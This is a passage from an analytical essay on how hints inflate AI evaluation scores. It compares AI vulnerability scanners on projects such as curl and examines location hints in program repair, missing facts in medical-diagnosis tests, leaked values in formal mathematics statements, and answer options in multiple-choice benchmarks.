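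That result could mean that the model was no better than earlier tools, or that those tools had left little to find. Later events somewhat favour the first explanation. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. AISLE has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the system, but the CVEs are public. At least some flaws had therefore remained in code that two leading scanners had reported as clean, so code that a scanner doesn't flag may still be unsound.

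A scanner's precision means little unless we know whether ordinary bugs count as correct reports. In November Anthropic's new scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Anthropic rated 44 of them low severity and one medium, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Stenberg found that 41 of the 45 (91%) identified some problem. VulnCheck looked at the 34 reports that curl had published and found that the developers had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity ones and not yet decided on nine. Of the 25 decided cases, 24% were vulnerabilities.

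In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that such reports are "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy.

### Three models on the same code

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison that the security company Echo ran in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same versions of three open-source projects, with the same scaffold and the same checks afterwards. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. One of these issues appeared in all three models' findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and the other 100 appeared in only one model's.

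Echo's results do not establish its conclusion that the choice of model determines which flaws a security team will see. If three equally good models each had a 16% chance of finding any given issue, and chance alone decided which ones they found, about 101 of 121 issues found would come from only one model each, 19 from two and one from all three. That is almost exactly Echo's result, and three runs of the *same* model could produce it too. The models may well have different strengths, but showing this would require running each model several times and checking whether its runs overlap more with each other than with the other models' runs.

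The same calculation implies that the three projects had about 300 such issues, so even the combined search missed more than half. This estimate is rough because it assumes all issues are equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find than others, the true number is probably higher.

Mythos had more validated findings overall than any other model, but its search cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. For the price of the Mythos run, Echo could have run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times or GLM-5.3 thirteen times, so the comparison doesn't show which model finds the most on the same budget.

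### What a count of new flaws can prove

Spending is also Epoch AI's main reason for caution about Glasswing. Across 21 large organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running Anthropic's models, so the increase may not be due to a much better model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for an equally large search. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

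Anthropic's Firefox example has the same weakness. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's post doesn't report what either search cost. Higher spending alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, because each further run tends to find fewer new flaws than the last. Ruling that explanation out would require rerunning Opus 4.6 on the same version with the same budget.

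People also chose which projects to search, and the number of finds depends heavily on that choice. A project that no AI system has scanned before may have many easy flaws, while a project like curl has few. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May and had reported flaws in 680 by November. It is unclear from these totals how many of the remaining projects had no flaws that the models could find and how many are waiting for review. The totals also combine results from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so they don't measure what any one model contributed.

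Still, the counts do prove something that no test on known flaws can. Anthropic's models, together with its scaffolds and reviewers, have found thousands of real flaws whose locations nobody had given them. To go further and claim that one system is better at discovery than another, a tester needs a comparison with these features:

- **The same code.** Every system should start from the same version, before any of them has reported flaws in it. Otherwise the second system gets only what the first one missed.
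- **An equal budget.** It should include the hours that people spend on checking.
- **All alarms counted.** If there are too many to check, the tester should draw a random sample from each system's full list.
- **Independent confirmation.** The people who judge the reports should not work for any of the developers, and ideally should not know which system wrote which report. A patch is stronger confirmation than a reviewer's verdict.

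Echo's test met the first of these and perhaps the third, but the budgets were unequal and Echo judged the findings itself. Glasswing has outside reviewers, though Anthropic engaged them. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details and expected readers to trust it. The public ledger partly addresses this by listing a cryptographic hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details.

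The same device could help measure what a system misses, which is the hardest thing to learn without a list of answers. A tester would publish a hash of every finding from a scan, including the doubtful ones, then wait a year and count how many of the flaws others had reported in that code were already on the list. Anthropic's ledger has 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates, so it is not yet complete enough for this.

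## The same problem in program repair, medicine and mathematics

Security testers usually reveal where a flaw is. Testers in other fields inflate scores in a similar way by revealing other information, such as the facts that matter in a medical case or the value a mathematical problem asks for.

### The faulty line in program repair

An automated repair tool writes patches for bugs. Before language models, most such tools ranked the lines of a program by suspicion, changed the most suspicious ones in turn, and ran the project's tests after each change. The usual ranking formula, Ochiai, also relies on the tests:

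suspiciousness = f / √((f + p) × F)

Here f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and F is the total number of failing tests. Suppose a program fails two tests. If both failing tests and no passing tests run a line, it scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. If six passing tests also run the line, its score falls to 2/√(8 × 2) = 0.5.

Researchers ranked program repair tools by how many bugs each had fixed, although the tools did not all start with the same information. Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018), in *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, examined 14 tools and found that one, HDRepair, had been tested on the assumption that the faulty method (a function in Java) was known. To measure how much such information helps, they built a simple repair tool called kPAR and ran it on 395 real Java bugs, giving it four different amounts of information and up to three hours per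 bug.

| Given to kPAR | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs repaired correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the automatic ranking | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| The faulty file | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| The faulty method | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| The faulty line | 55 | 36 | 65% |

Telling kPAR the faulty line doubled the number of correct repairs, from 18 to 36. Seven of the 18 extra repairs were of bugs whose faulty line the automatic ranking had never listed. With less information, kPAR had run out of time on five others, stopped at a wrong patch that passed the tests on three, and repaired only some of several faulty places on the last three.

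The usual ranking software listed no faulty line for 132 of the 395 bugs in the set. A tool that depended on this ranking had almost no chance of repairing those bugs, however good its patches were.

*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most evaluations of neural repair assume perfect knowledge of the bug's location. In that study's test on 100 Java bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 19.0% when given the faulty function and 2.8% when given three candidate functions picked by an automatic tool. The candidates included the faulty function for only 28 bugs, which by itself would reduce 19.0% to about 5.3%. Having to choose among the candidates probably explains much of the remaining drop, since the models also did worse when the faulty function was among them.

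Other systems lose much less. *DebugRepair* (2026) reports that its system kept 73% of its correct repairs with GPT-3.5, and 76% with DeepSeek-V3, when an automatic ranking of likely bug locations replaced the true location. It can debug the running program, whereas Claude had only the text of three functions.

A location hint can also hide the difference between two systems. Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, ran two repair systems, both using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, on 640 faulty C++ programs from programming contests.

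| Location given | Repaired by CodeCorrector | Repaired by ChatRepair |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty lines | 295 | 292 |
| The region around them | 179 | 237 |
| None | 112 | 205 |

The systems tie when the tester marks the faulty lines, but without that help ChatRepair repairs almost twice as many programs. The invented models A and B in the earlier table behaved the same way. Here the difference comes from the scaffold, since the systems use the same model.

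Coding agents that can search a whole project need the hint much less. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of old GitHub issues, varying how much help it got. They also had a model rewrite the bug reports to remove clues to the bug's location.

| Added to the bug report | Solved, original reports | Solved, location clues removed |
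|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| The file | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| The function or class | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| The function or class, and the cause of the bug | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Giving the location added at most 4.6 points. In 99% of its unaided runs, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a file that the official repair had changed, so it rarely needed help finding the right file. The hint mainly saved work. With the rewritten reports, naming the function or class cut the agent's token use by 39%. Each task had only one run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. The last row gives an idea of how large such chance differences can be, because removing clues from a report should not raise the score.

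These agents may have remembered some of the repairs, since SWE-bench Verified is old and public. But naming the function or class also added only 3.6 points on 221 bugs from the newer SWE-bench Pro.

Location hints still matter in security. A bug report describes a symptom that an agent can trace to its cause, but someone auditing a kernel for unknown flaws has no symptom to start from.

### The selected facts in a medical case

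A written medical case reveals which facts matter, because by the time a doctor writes it up, somebody has asked the right questions, ordered the tests and left out most of the dead ends. A model that reads the case only has to interpret evidence that others have already gathered.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well language models help when an ordinary person has to supply the facts. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios each, and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

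| Who named at least one relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The table shows two losses. One is the drop of about 26 points from the first row to the average of the second. Much of this drop is due to missing facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also misread some messages, so 26 points is an upper estimate of the loss from missing facts alone.

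At least 34 more points are lost because participants left relevant conditions out of their answers even after the model had named them. Choosing among the suggestions was hard, because the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of the suggestions were relevant. Participants who used a model did worse at naming conditions than the control group, and no better at choosing what to do.

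Testing with simulated participants hides most of this second loss. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores across the ten scenarios were also unrelated to real people's scores on this question. A tester who wants to know how the public would fare therefore needs real users. The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or explain their answers more clearly.

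A test without human users can isolate the drop in performance caused by missing facts. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 1,000 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the static version, the model receives everything the patient could report and every test result. In the interactive version, it starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, and to request tests, whose results come from the original case.

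All seven models scored 25 to 37 points lower when they had to ask questions. To find out why, the researchers gave the other models the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, with its diagnoses removed. The table shows the share of correct or partly correct diagnoses for five of the seven.

| Model | Full case | Own interview | GLM 5.3 Flash's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
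| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |

GPT-6 Luna ranks first when given the full case but third when it has to get the facts by asking questions. Llama 4 Scout's score doubles when it works from GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews instead of its own, so most of its difficulty is in choosing what to ask. The comparison is imperfect because the interviews include GLM 5.3 Flash's written readings of X-rays and other images, which gave the other models some of its reasoning along with the facts.

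Even with the best interview, GPT-6 Luna scores 27.6 points lower than it does on full cases. Some of that gap may have little to do with skill at questioning. Full cases include results from tests, such as biopsies, that can settle the diagnosis by themselves, so the text sometimes nearly gives the answer. The cases also go back to 1992, and a model may be more likely to recall a published case when given the full text.

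The interactive version also leaks information. If the model requests a test that the original doctors did not order, it is told that the test is unavailable, which suggests the test was not needed for the diagnosis.

Smaller or earlier experiments found an effect in the same direction. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis in 69% of cases with full information and 35% in a simulated oral examination. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) found an average fall of about 20% across several models and datasets. It also found that GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 when given full cases but trailed them when it had to get the information by asking questions.

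### The value in a formal statement

Mathematicians can write a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step of a proof. This makes grading reliable, but the translation into formal language can give away the answer.

Take the problem "Find the smallest value of x + 4/x for positive x." A theorem has to assert something, so a translator might write: "For every positive x, x + 4/x is at least 4, and for some positive x it equals 4." The original problem asked for the 4. With the value in hand, a solver can multiply the inequality by x and rearrange it:

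x² − 4x + 4 ≥ 0, which is (x − 2)² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, and this one is zero when x is 2, so the proof is complete. A solver who isn't given the value must first find that it is 4, for instance with calculus. That is easy here, but in a hard competition problem it may be most of the work.

The size of this hint depends on the question. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and all are equally likely, the statement supplies about 10 bits. If the problem asks whether a claim is true, a request to prove it supplies one bit. Either hint can help more than its size suggests, because the answer often points to a method of proof, as the 4 does above.

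*PutnamBench* (2024) deals with this by keeping the answer separate. It contains formal versions of 640 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students in the United States and Canada. Every problem requires a proof, and some also require a number, a set or a verdict on whether a statement is true. For problems with a numerical solution, the benchmark takes the solution out of the theorem. Testers can then run the same problem informed, with the value inserted, or blind, with the model left to find it.

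If the value is left blank, however, a model could fill the gap with "the smallest value of x + 4/x for positive x", which is correct by definition. A proof checker might accept this, so the grader must also require an explicit answer, such as a number written in digits.

Some problems ask only for a proof, so they have no answer to give away. *PutnamBench* illustrates a formal proof with a 1988 problem, which asks for a proof that every composite number can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive whole numbers. If the number is a × b, the choice x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 works, and the rest is routine algebra. The solver has to find that choice in either version, so including such problems would dilute the difference between the versions. A tester who wants to measure the effect of the hint should leave them out.

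Formal mathematics largely avoids the problem of false alarms because the checker rejects any attempted proof of a false statement, so a model gains nothing by agreeing with every suggestion. The score can still overstate the model's ability to find answers, even though the proofs it counts are correct.

### The answer among the options

A multiple-choice question contains its answer. One way this helps a model is by letting it test the options instead of solving the problem, which is legitimate but changes the task. For example, if a question asks which number satisfies x³ − 2x = 21 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can try each number and find that 3 works, since 27 − 6 = 21.

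The options can also reveal the answer without the question. The right one may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or the wrong ones may be implausible in any context. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that many questions in popular benchmarks can be answered from the options alone.

The standard correction for guessing does not remove this effect. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and can rule out two wrong options on each of the others by their appearance. It will score 40% + 60%/2 = 70%. The correction assumes blind guessing among all four options:

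corrected score = (70% − 25%) / (100% − 25%) = 60%

That is still 20 points above what the model knows. (The figures are invented.)

The paper proposes showing the model only the question, without the multiple-choice options, and letting it answer freely. A second model then compares the reply with the reference answer. The second model needs the reference because a model that grades without it agrees poorly with human graders. The rankings of several models changed significantly under this method, so the options do not help every model equally.

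Showing a model only the options detects shortcuts, but it does not measure how much the options help a model that can also read the question. Removing the options measures both effects together. Some questions, such as "Which of these statements is false?", cannot be answered without the options, and a tester who drops such questions must drop them from both versions before comparing scores.

Medical examination questions often contain both this hint and the one in written cases, since they supply the relevant facts as well as the options. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from the MedQA benchmark that covered the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model answered the matching scenario correctly.

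### Controls that work in more than one field

| Field | What the tester supplies | What the model no longer has to do | Version without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | The place | Search the code | The whole project and the bug report |
| Medicine | The relevant facts | Decide what to ask and which tests to order | The same case as an interview |
| Formal mathematics | The value | Find the answer before proving it | The same theorem with the value left blank |
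| Multiple choice | A list that includes the answer | Produce the answer | The same question without options |

Comparing blind and informed runs works in all four fields, but it takes more effort in some than in others. Deleting a list of options takes seconds, while turning a written case into an interview requires a simulated patient, a store of test results and checks that neither reveals too much.

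Tests for false alarms are harder to transfer. Both medical studies used only cases with something to diagnose, so they could not measure how often a model finds an illness in a healthy person. The medical counterpart of repaired code would be a patient with the same complaint but normal test results. Multiple-choice tests can include questions whose options are all wrong, to check whether the model says so.

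In program repair, false hints usually lowered agents' success rates. Shi and colleagues tested three models with each of six automatic localization tools, whose output was sometimes wrong. When a tool's list contained no correct location, agents solved fewer tasks with the list than without it in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and tool. The largest drop was from 60.4% to 48.1%, for GPT-5.6 Luna on 106 tasks. The tasks were the same with and without the list, so their difficulty does not explain the drop.

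Agents differed in how well they recovered from wrong suggestions. When every suggested file was wrong and the agent began with one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna went on to reach the right file in 83% to 91% of the Java bugs, depending on the tool, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 35% to 49%. A security test could use decoy functions to reveal the same difference between models.

The exchange of interviews in *Hx2Dx* would also be useful in security. A tester could record which files one system opened during a blind search and give those files to a second model, without the first system's conclusions. If the second model recognises a flaw that the first system missed, the first system looked in the right place but failed to recognise the flaw. In the FreeBSD dispute, the tester could have given the small models the hundreds of files that Mythos Preview had examined, then counted both hits and false alarms.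 That would have tested the small models on a realistic selection of code at a fraction of the cost of scanning all 35,000 files.
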